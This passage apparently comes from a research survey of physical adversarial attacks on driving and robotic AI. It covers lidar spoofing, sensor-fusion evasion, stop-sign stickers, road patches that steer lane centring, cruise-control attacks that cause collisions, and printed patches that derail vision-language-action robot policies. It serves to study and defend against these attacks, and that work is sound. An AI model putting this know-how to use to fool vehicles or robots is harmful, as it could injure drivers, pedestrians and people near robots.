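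The third assumption is that light reflected inside the lens will not resemble an object. In ordinary cameras, reflections usually take the shape of the polygonal opening behind the lens. In thermal cameras, which have round openings and special lens materials, a reflection keeps the shape of its source. It appears on the opposite side of the image's centre from the source, so an attacker can predict its position. But the source had to be within one or two metres of the camera, and movement weakened the effect. At walking pace, the three detectors falsely reported a person in 76%, 28% and 24% of images.

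### Tape and invisible light

Software that locates objects assumes that light reaches the sensor along a known path. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack, in which someone sticks a particular tape over a camera or lidar. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that the attacker has to touch the car but can reach both sensors from outside. Judging by the name, the tape probably makes objects appear in the wrong place, which would be harder to notice than a blocked lens. Laskov gives no measurements, so the practical danger is unclear. A scratch on the lens cover can have a related effect, turning a bright lamp into a streak across the picture.

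Cameras without an infrared filter record light that people cannot see. *Invisible Reflections* describes an attack that reflects infrared laser light off a traffic sign to make a recognition system misread it, while the sign looks normal to passers-by.

### False and missing lidar returns

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long each reflection takes to return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a return after 100 nanoseconds means a surface 15 metres away. This calculation relies on the received light being the sensor's own pulse, reflected straight back from the first surface it hit.

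An attacker can fire laser pulses at a lidar sensor, timed to pass for real reflections. A pulse that arrives 33 nanoseconds after the sensor fires registers as a surface 5 metres away. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attack meant to create false obstacles at about this distance, which are the most likely to cause an immediate driving error. The attacker can work from the roadside or a neighbouring vehicle but has to keep the laser aimed at a moving sensor.

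False pulses can also make real obstacles disappear. *You Can't See Me* (2022) explains that the sensor gives priority to strong reflections, and that driving software discards points very close to the sensor's housing. A strong false return at very short range therefore replaces the real one, and the software then discards it. On one commercial lidar, the attack could remove points across 45 degrees, which is more than eight metres wide at a distance of ten metres, or at least two traffic lanes.

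An attacker can also do without a laser by using a mirror to deflect the lidar's pulses. *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains that mirrors and polished metal can cause wrong distances or ghost objects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) studies mirrors as a deliberate attack. A reflective sheet on the road can also leave a gap in the lidar's points that resembles the shadow behind a car, and a detector may then report a car that isn't there. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues) demonstrates this attack at distances from 1 to 14 metres and presents a validation method that stopped it every time.

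### Whether several sensors protect one another

Many vehicles combine several sensors, a technique called sensor fusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs. Early fusion joins the raw data or simple features. Mid-level fusion processes each sensor's data separately, then combines the internal representations. Late fusion keeps the processing separate until close to the output.

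The benefit of combining sensors depends on how the system treats disagreement between them. If a car brakes only when camera and lidar both report an obstacle, false lidar points alone cannot make it brake, but hiding an obstacle from either sensor is enough to prevent braking. If one report is enough to make it brake, an attacker must hide an obstacle from both sensors but can create a false one by fooling either.

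Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that simple lidar spoofing did not disrupt camera-lidar fusion, because the false points did not match the camera image. They then designed an attack that keeps the two sensors consistent. A camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so a point 1 metre to the side and 10 metres ahead appears at the same place in the image as one 2 metres to the side and 20 metres ahead. The camera's box around a car therefore corresponds to a widening wedge of space, or frustum, and false lidar points anywhere in that wedge match the image. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that this frustum attack compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, some of which used lidar alone and others lidar with a camera. Duke University's *Security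 Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that three specialised defences failed to detect it.

Also in 2021, Cao and colleagues attacked camera and lidar together with a single object. A printed pattern changes what a camera records but has little effect on lidar distances, whereas an object's shape affects both. They used optimisation, which most attacks on sensors do not, to find shapes that fusion-based detectors would miss, then 3D-printed the objects. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, the objects evaded every fusion-based detector tested. Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* quotes a later study that extended the idea to radar. On a real test vehicle, two small objects continuously hid a car from a system that combined lidar, camera and radar.

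Even an attack on one sensor can succeed if the model depends heavily on it. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on recorded drives, altering one sensor's data at a time. Moderate blur or lens distortion in the camera images severely degraded object detection and distance estimates, while changes to the radar data had much smaller effects. They attribute the difference to the models' dependence on detailed camera data and their heavy filtering of sparse radar points. The radar's apparent robustness therefore partly reflects how little the models use it, which also limits how much it can help when the camera fails.

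*What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reported the opposite result for vehicles with lidar, so the weak point depends on the vehicle's design. In these vehicles, attacks on the camera alone had limited effect, and lidar was the critical sensor.

Models that combine thermal and ordinary cameras also failed when only the thermal images changed. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two such models by adding the effects of a heat source to recorded thermal images and leaving the matching ordinary images unchanged. Average precision for pedestrians was at least 0.94 before the attack and fell by 0.31 in one model and 0.80 in the other. In the best conditions for the attacker, false pedestrians created by reflections fooled one model in 98% of images and the other in 91%. The model fooled in 98% of images gives priority to thermal data on the assumption that ordinary cameras work poorly at night.

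Nobody has yet tested whether sensor fusion stops the pulsed-light attack. Domeke and colleagues expect that radar or lidar could still detect a pedestrian or an obstacle when the camera fails. But these sensors may not be able to read a sign or tell which colour a traffic light shows.

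## When a fooled detector leads to a wrong action by the vehicle

A fooled detector does not always make a car run a stop sign or hit something, because tracking, memory, planning and control can each absorb the error, though they sometimes prolong it.

### Why a tracker tolerates missed frames

Many trackers start a track when the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and delete the track when the detector has missed the object in R consecutive frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and H = 4 and R = 40 for a research tracker.

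Suppose a sticker makes the detector miss a stop sign in 60% of frames, independently in each frame. If the tracker is already following the sign, the chance that the detector misses it in all of the next six frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The chance of 40 misses in a row is about one in 750 million. The attacker is more likely to succeed by preventing a track from starting. The chance that the detector finds the sign in four given consecutive frames is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so over the 45 frames in which our car approaches the sign, a track starts in only about half of all drives.

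Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how attacks on stop-sign detectors affect a whole driving system. They printed stop signs with published attacks, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along the direction of driving. From the videos, they measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, planner and controller, and dropped its detections at random at the measured rates. The attacks' average success rate per frame ranged from 5% to 71%, depending on the attack and detector, but the car never passed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour).

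The highest of those rates, 71%, is also inflated, because it averages nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 never detected the unaltered sign either. The average over the other four ranges is 35%. On the other hand, losing detections at random may make the car look too safe, because glare or an awkward angle can last for many frames, and consecutive misses are more likely to delete a track.

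Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the vehicle. First, they gave more weight to signs that appear small in the image, whereas earlier attacks had weighted all sizes equally. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = f·L/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s², so it appears small in far more frames than it appears large. Second, they ignored distances at which the car can no longer stop in time and concentrated on the stretch before the braking point.

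The two changes together raised the rate of stop-sign violations from zero to about 70% on average. Against YOLOv5, the attack succeeded in only 10% of runs at 25 miles per hour, even with an extra smoothness term, but in 80% at 30 and in all runs at 35. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign appears smaller and is easier to hide.

Some older attacks succeeded at the system level. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from the detector caused collisions in about 47% of runs in its original form and 82% after redesign.

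### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign attacks on four commercially available car models from 2023 and 2024, labelled C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. Each car shows its driver the signs it has recognised. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

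They chose three attacks that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests: RP2, from the group that put stickers on a stop sign in 2017, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The resulting six attacks, applied to five pairs of car and sign, gave 30 combinations.

The researchers drove past each altered sign three times on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park with a speed limit of 5 miles per hour. Each drive counted as one attempt, and the attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The tests did not measure whether the car braked.

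The attack failed on all three drives in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on all three in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors in the original papers. FTE had the highest original rate, 89.8%, and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it had no effect on any of these four.

Three drives provide little evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail on all three one time in eight. The overall result is much firmer and shows that attacks that succeed on research detectors do not reliably work on commercial cars.

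### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues looked for a reason and found that most of the cars keep signs in memory for much longer than a tracker would. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did.

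They call this spatial memorisation because the car keeps a sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, however long that takes. By their account, an ordinary tracker keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds.

This design makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because a single detection can be enough to put a sign into memory. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore prevent every such detection.

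Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest detection time that puts a sign into memory. The car covers v·t metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(v·t) segments, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign. If the attack succeeds in segment j with probability fⱼ, and the segments are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

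appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

The second formula is 1 minus the probability that the attack fails in every segment. In practice, researchers measure success rates over n ranges of distance that do not match these segments. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore use the rate for each range in every segment that falls within it, which raises each measured rate to the power m/n:

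SysHA = Πᵢ (fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack against the whole system, and SysAA is the same for an appearing attack.

Suppose a car approaches a sign from 30 metres away at 30 miles per hour and needs 0.45 seconds to memorise it. The car covers 6 metres in that time, so the approach divides into five segments. If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each segment, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An appearing attack, which must succeed in at least one, works with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. A conventional average would give both attacks a 50% success rate.

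The formulas assume that the five segments are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the light on a given day makes the attack succeed in all five segments or fail in all five, both probabilities return to 50%. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, so the formulas may exaggerate the difference between hiding and appearing.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied SysHA to the three hiding attacks, using new outdoor measurements. They averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorisation times of up to one second. The table compares these results with the average success rate per frame.

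| Attack | Detector it was computed on: per frame | Same detector: SysHA | Six other detectors: per frame | Six other detectors: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 has a respectable per-frame success rate against the detector it was designed to fool, but it works poorly over a whole approach. It hides the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and one weak range is enough to reveal the sign. For appearing attacks made with SIB, the estimated system-level success rate was 87.6% against the original detector and 64.2% against the others.

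### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang, Xie and colleagues' results give little support to their own suggestion that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on commercial cars.

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
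| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

If memory were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to attack, but every attack on it failed. Both successful attacks were on a car that remembers signs. The numbers are too small to show that memory makes no difference, because if two successes fell at random among 30 combinations, neither would be on C1 about 63% of the time. But something other than memory must have protected C1, and it may have protected the other cars too. The simplest explanation is that the attacks transferred poorly, since the cars' detectors may differ from both surrogates.

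The similarity between the estimated 11% to 14.5% for unfamiliar detectors and the measured 6.67% is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the estimates are for 25 to 35 miles per hour and the cars drove at 5. The lower speed gave the cars many more chances to detect each sign. In the example above, driving at 5 miles per hour would divide the approach into 30 segments instead of five, and a hiding attack with a 50% chance of success in each segment would hide the sign in all 30 about once in a billion attempts.

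The two successes are striking for the same reason. The stickers must have hidden the stop sign at almost every distance to keep it out of C2's memory on three slow drives. C2's detector was the weakness, and its memory could not compensate.

The formulas also imply that false signs are a greater threat to drivers than hidden ones, but the team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so this prediction still has to be tested on the road.

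### A road patch that steers the car

Lane centring is a driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A network finds the lane lines in each frame, and the controller steers the car midway between them without keeping a list of objects from earlier frames, so an error can reach the steering quickly.

A car's mechanics limit how far one fooled frame can move it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. On the cars they considered, the steering angle can change by only 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees between camera frames. At 45 miles per hour, one fooled frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

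Errors in the same direction add up. The steering angle grows with time, the car's heading changes faster as the angle grows, and the sideways movement builds on both. A second of consistent errors can therefore move the car thousands of times as far as an error in one frame does. But as the car turns, the camera's view of the patch changes, so the attacker has to plan for the views that the attack creates.

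Sato and colleagues combined recorded video with a model of the car's motion. At each step they predicted how the attacked car would move and redrew the road as seen from its new position. They then adjusted a pattern of grey stains on a simulated road patch so that the detected lane bent to one side throughout.

The attack was tested on 80 scenarios from real driving recordings. It counted as successful if the vehicle left its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time to a hazard. This required a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average. The table shows how much the motion model contributed.

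| Length of patch | With motion model | Random views of a single frame |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% |

The team added these patches digitally to recorded video. For a physical test, they printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and placed openpilot's camera in front of them. The system output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the calculated prediction of 23.4 degrees.

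They then tested the consequences on a Toyota Camry at about 28 miles per hour, with cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten drives with the attack and in none of the ten drives without it. In these tests, the researchers fed a recorded attack into the software at the output of the lane-detection network rather than placing a patch on the road. They had shown that a printed patch could fool the network and that a fooled network could cause a collision, but had not tested the whole sequence on a full-size road. The patch would also be hard to install unnoticed, since it was 5.4 metres wide and tens of metres long.

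The Camry's other safety functions did not help. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detection as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten drives, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated.

A controller can reduce how far an attack moves the car sideways by accounting for the network's uncertainty about the lane. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports that this cut the deviation by 55% to 91% in simulation. Without it, the patches had moved the car by 0.8 to 1.2 metres. The remaining deviation would be at most about 0.54 metres, too little to leave a highway lane by Sato and colleagues' measure but possibly enough to leave a lane on a local road.

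### Cruise control that speeds up behind another vehicle

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed on a clear road and slows down behind a slower vehicle. An attack can cause a crash by making the system miss the vehicle ahead or overestimate its distance.

Guo, Dipalma and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, explain why openpilot's radar does not prevent this. Radar measures distance and speed accurately but cannot tell whether an object is a vehicle, so the software looks for a matching radar object only if the camera network reports a vehicle with a confidence above 0.5. If the camera network misses the vehicle, the software does not use the radar's measurement of it.

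Guo and colleagues computed a patch for the back of a truck that lowered the network's confidence in detecting the truck and also increased the estimated distance to it. In a simulated drive, the truck slowed from 40 miles per hour and the car at first slowed behind it. At about 22 metres the patch took effect, and the car later accelerated and hit the truck. For two seconds during this approach, changes in light and background let the network detect the truck again, but the car slowed only a little because the network still estimated that the truck was far away. An attack on detection alone might have failed at that point.

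A detector that recovers late from an attack may still not prevent a collision. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that openpilot's camera could no longer detect the vehicle ahead once it was within about 2 metres. Openpilot also crashed without any attack in one scenario, in which the vehicle ahead braked sharply on a curve. Researchers therefore need to run every scenario without an attack before they blame a patch for a collision.

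Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, assumed a more powerful attacker who could alter openpilot's live camera images. They computed faint changes to the image of the vehicle ahead while the car was moving, and started the attack only when the car's speed and distance from that vehicle made a collision likely.

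In 1,000 simulated drives with no safety functions, every attack caused a collision, while the same image changes made at random times caused collisions only 3.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues then added a simulated driver and automatic emergency braking. Attacks still succeeded 82.6% of the time when the emergency brake used the same altered images as the cruise control, and 48.7% of the time when it had its own camera. Even with its own camera, the brake often reacted too late because the car closed the gap so gradually.

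These rates depend on the simulated driver, which took over when the image changes exceeded a set strength. At the default setting, the driver rarely took over. At the two most sensitive settings, the success rate fell to 20.4% and then to zero.

The shared camera also gives an intruder a reason to alter images instead of overwriting commands, although overwriting commands was easier on the model cars of Nguyen and colleagues. Altered images caused errors in both functions at once, but when Zhou and colleagues changed the acceleration command directly, the emergency brake still received accurate images, and only 20.3% of attacks succeeded.

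The researchers tested the attack on a real Lexus running openpilot, which followed a dummy car made of plastic pipe with a photograph of a car's rear on the back. The Lexus followed the dummy safely until the attack was introduced, and then ran into it. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, less than the 2.5 seconds an average driver needs to react.

Attackers can also target the tracker. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2020) considers manipulations that keep a collision-warning system from detecting danger until the driver can no longer avoid the crash.

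### Demonstrations on Tesla cars in 2019 and 2020

The best-known demonstrations on commercial cars are several years old and used earlier software. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), stickers on the road led a Tesla into the lane for oncoming traffic. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the team first found that Autopilot coped well with damaged or hidden lane lines, then used only three stickers to make it follow a lane that did not exist.

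Sato and colleagues pointed out that the stretch of road had no lane lines, and that lane centring is not designed for such roads. When they drew false lines on roads with real ones, openpilot left its lane in only 2.5% of scenarios, even though the false lines were 12 metres long and Tencent's stickers had covered less than 5 metres. In a reply quoted in The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, Tesla stressed that the researchers had altered the car's physical surroundings. Tencent also steered a Tesla with a wireless gamepad, but did so by ordinary hacking of the car's software.

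In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign. Older Tesla cars read the limit as 85, and their cruise control began to accelerate. In the same year, Nassi and colleagues showed that Autopilot could react to a stop sign that flashed briefly on a roadside screen. Fooling the detector this briefly can be enough for an appearing attack, which makes it detect a false object, but would not hide a real sign for the car's whole approach.

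### Planning an attack over several steps

Each of these attacks targets a single function, such as lane centring. Choi and colleagues ask how an attacker should act when the goal takes several steps and some parts of the car are easier to fool than others. They describe the car as a state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by taking actions. Their example has six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking.

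The attacker knows the state machine and wants the car to reach a particular state, such as stopped, as soon as possible. In each state s, the attacker picks an action a† and succeeds in forcing it with a known probability α. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway, choosing each action a with probability P(a|s). The chance of moving to state s′ is then

T(s, a†, s′) = α · [a† leads to s′] + (1 − α) · Σₐ P(a|s) · [a leads to s′]

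where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Together with a reward for reaching the target, worth less the later it comes, this defines a Markov decision process. Standard algorithms can solve it. The solution is a policy, which gives the attacker's best action for every state.

The attacker has to plan ahead, because the first step most likely to succeed can be part of a worse route. In a simplified example with invented odds, suppose a car is keeping its lane and the attacker wants it to stop. The attacker can make it start parking with probability 0.9 and then stop with probability 0.2, or make it decelerate with probability 0.5 and then stop with probability 0.8. If one failure ends the attempt, the first route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

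In the model of Choi and colleagues, the attacker can try again after a failure. If each failure left the car in the same state, the first route would take 1/0.9 + 1/0.2, or about 6.1 steps on average, and the second 1/0.5 + 1/0.8, or 3.25. The second route is still better. The attacker's best action while the car is keeping its lane therefore depends on how well the models used in parking and decelerating resist attack, even if the car is using neither at that moment.

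Choi and colleagues present this model as work in progress and have not tested it on a vehicle. Real attacks may also cause a third action that neither the attacker nor the car intended, which the model does not yet include. Estimating α would be difficult because the success rates in the experiments above vary with speed, distance and light, and because a car that remembers signs responds to what it saw a minute ago. The state machine would have to include that memory. Two cars may both be keeping their lane, but if one has already recognised a stop sign, only the other can still miss it.

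## Attacks on models that choose the robot's action themselves

Most of the vehicles described so far detect objects first and then plan around them. A growing number of robots use a single network, called a policy, that takes in a camera image and outputs a movement. Let xₜ be the image at step t, l the instruction, sₜ the physical state of the robot and its surroundings, and aₜ the action. Then

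aₜ = f(xₜ, l)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

where f is the policy and T is the physics of the scene. As in any closed loop, a wrong action also changes the next image. There is no list of detected objects for a tracker to smooth or an engineer to check, which also makes such a controller hard to monitor.

The harm from a small error depends on whether the policy corrects it. Suppose a patch pushes a robot's gripper 1 millimetre to one side at every step. If the policy removes a fifth of the accumulated error with each new image, the error levels off at about 5 millimetres, and the gripper may still grasp the object. If the patch also prevents the correction, the gripper is 5 centimetres off after 50 steps. Suppose the policy also gets worse as it leaves the situations it was trained on, which adds 5% to the error at each step. The gripper then ends up 21 centimetres off after the same 50 steps.

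### Early attacks on game-playing policies

Researchers first studied these attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In 2017 Huang and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to policies that played Atari video games from the screen image. The changes lowered the scores sharply, though a person would hardly notice them. Changes computed on one policy also worked, though less well, on other policies for the same game, even those trained with a different algorithm. The attacker in these tests altered the pixels of each frame. Doing this on a robot would require access to its software.

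In 2020 Gleave and colleagues showed that an opponent's behaviour can itself be an attack. They used simulated humanoid robots that compete in pairs, such as one trying to run past the other. They kept one robot's policy fixed and trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent often won without blocking its rival, by lying on the ground in strange postures that made the rival lose its balance. The rival did better against this opponent when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, so the cause was what the policy observed and not physical contact. Every observation was accurate, so a check for falsified sensor data would not have detected the attack.

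### One patch against five robot policies

Vision-language-action models control robot arms from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". OpenVLA, an open model that many of these studies attack, outputs seven numbers at each step, which set the gripper's change of position, its rotation and whether it opens or closes. World action models do the same job but also learn to predict how the scene will change.

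Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, attacked both kinds with a printed-style square, 25 centimetres wide, that lies on the table under an object the robot has to move. They computed the pattern on a single world action model, FastWAM:

1. They took one recorded moment from each of ten tasks and drew the patch into the views of both cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist. They adjusted its perspective and left out any part that an object or the arm would cover.
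2. They ran FastWAM on the images with and without the patch and recorded the internal numbers H from which it computes its next 32 movements.
3. They changed the patch's colours to make the two sets of numbers differ more, and repeated the process 8,000 times.

They measured the difference in two ways, which gave two patches:

relative RMS distance = ‖H_patch − H_clean‖ / ‖H_clean‖

cosine distance = 1 − cos(H_patch, H_clean)

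The first formula grows with any change, while the second grows only when the direction changes. Unlike the objective for hiding a person, which lowers one detector's confidence, neither formula specifies a particular wrong output. One pattern can therefore disrupt tasks that need very different movements.

Liu and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks. Each policy made 100 attempts per group, and an attempt succeeded if the robot completed the whole task. As a control, they put a randomly coloured square of the same size in the same place. The table gives average success rates.

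| Policy | No patch | Random patch | RMS patch | Cosine patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source of the patches) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% |

The computed pattern matters less on FastWAM than on LaWAM, although the cosine patch lowers success by similar amounts on both, 63 and 62 points respectively. A random square lowers success by 33 points on FastWAM and only 7 on LaWAM, so more than half of the damage to FastWAM comes from having an unfamiliar object on the table. In the Spatial tasks, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of attempts with the random patch and 58% with the RMS patch, so computing the pattern gained the attacker nothing there.

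The distinction also matters to developers, because a policy that fails whenever something strange lies on the table needs more varied training data, whether or not anyone attacks it. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal LaWAM's weakness, because exposing it takes a computed pattern.

The patch's position mattered as much as its content. When the researchers moved the cosine patch to three spots on the table chosen without regard to the object, success rates recovered to between 81% and 91% for LaWAM and between 73% and 86% for FastWAM, so the optimised patch did less harm in these spots than a random patch did under the object.

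An attacker can use this to choose which object the robot will mishandle. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object without recomputing it. The five policies together completed only 10 of 300 attempts with the RMS patch and 7 with the cosine patch. In 87% and 90% of the failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly. The test did not include a random patch, and all six tasks came from the group in which random squares harmed FastWAM most. It is therefore stronger evidence that the patch's position determines which object is mishandled than of how much the pattern contributes.

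### Why some patches transfer between robots

The first patches against OpenVLA pushed its output away from the correct movement, and making them required access to all of the model's parameters. The attack in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* by Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) needs only the parameters of the encoders, the parts that turn the image and the instruction into lists of numbers. The attack changes the image's numbers as much as possible and disrupts their match with the instruction's numbers. The attacker doesn't have to know what kind of arm the model controls.

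Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, give a reason why such patches should transfer. They found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's image features from another's. If z stands for the surrogate's features and the target's are zA plus an error, then a patch that shifts the surrogate's features by Δz shifts the target's by at least

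σ_min(A) · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which the matrix A stretches any direction, and ε limits how much the patch can change the error. The guarantee is weak if A nearly flattens some direction or if ε is large, and the unexplained 35% leaves room for that.

Their patch, computed on OpenVLA, lowered the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25% to 5.75%. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained relative of OpenVLA, so this was a favourable case for transfer. On other versions, each retrained for one group of tasks, success fell only to 43.5%. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to FastWAM, an unrelated model, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 66% of its tasks with the resulting patch. The adaptation may have weakened the attack, but the results fit the pattern in image classifiers, where transfer depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

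Researchers disagree about what the patches exploit. Patches computed to cause wrong movements often come to resemble a robot's gripper. Lu and colleagues regard this as overfitting to one robot. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a false arm should confuse every such model, because each has to find its own arm in the picture before it can plan a movement. Their attack weakens the model's internal features of the real arm and gives the patch the features of an arm. They computed the patch on OpenVLA with recordings of real robots, then tested it in simulation on models of three designs. The table shows how often the robot failed its task, averaged over the four groups.

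| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 5% | 8% |
| Random noise | 32% | 7% | 10% |
| Ordinary picture of a robot arm | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Best older optimised patch | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| VLA-Hijack | 100% | 74% | 18% |

An ordinary picture of an arm harmed OpenVLA more than any of the older patches did, which supports Fu and colleagues. But the picture had little effect on the other two designs, and Fu and colleagues' own attack lost nearly all its effect on UniVLA when they removed the part that suppresses the real arm. Making the model lose track of the arm it controls therefore seems to transfer between designs, but imitating an arm is not enough.

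CronusVLA was the most resistant of the three models. It bases its movements on several successive frames, whereas OpenVLA uses one. The earlier frames may help by providing more evidence of where the arm is, but the models also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

### An attacker who sees only the beginning of a task

Many attacks assume that the attacker can record the whole task before computing the patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can record only the first 10 to 40 steps of tasks capped at 220 to 520 steps. The attacker then computes one fixed patch for the rest of the task. This took about 50 seconds on a single processor, compared with 6 to 13 minutes for an attack that used the full recording.

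The method reads the model's attention, which indicates how strongly each word of the instruction draws on each part of the picture, and puts the patch where attention is highest. The pattern then has two aims. One is to move the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away from the real bowl. The other is to bend the arm's path. The method tries 100 possible directions, fits a smooth curve r(t) through the arm's past positions and each possible continuation, and computes the curvature

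κ(t) = ‖r′(t) × r″(t)‖ / ‖r′(t)‖³

The attack pushes the model's movements in the direction that bends the arm's path most sharply. In most cases, the arm's direction changed by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as the patch appeared.

With 30 observed steps, OpenVLA failed in 81% of simulated attempts. Wang and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it includes attempts that would have failed anyway. Fu and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails about a quarter of the time with no patch. With ten observed steps, the failure rate in the Spatial group was 33%, not far above the 27% that Fu and colleagues measured there with random noise. The attacker also needs access to the model's attention and other internal information, so they could not attack a closed commercial robot unless a patch made using another model also worked on it.

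In one of the few experiments on a real arm that counted successes, Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimetre patch and mounted it on a stand facing the overhead camera. In 50 trials per condition, the robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. These drops are too large to be due to chance. But the experiment did not include a random patch, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the patch's specific pattern. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a random square alone lowered FastWAM's success rate by 51 points in the group of tasks called Long.

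### Steering the robot to a chosen movement

An attack that only aims to make a robot fail at its task may cause anything from a slight miss to a dangerous swing of the arm. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead chose a movement in advance, such as staying still or moving forward, and looked for a patch that would produce it. To make the patch look like an ordinary picture, they started from a normal image, partly covered it with noise and had an image generator restore it, adjusting each stage of the restoration to make the image more likely to cause the chosen movement.

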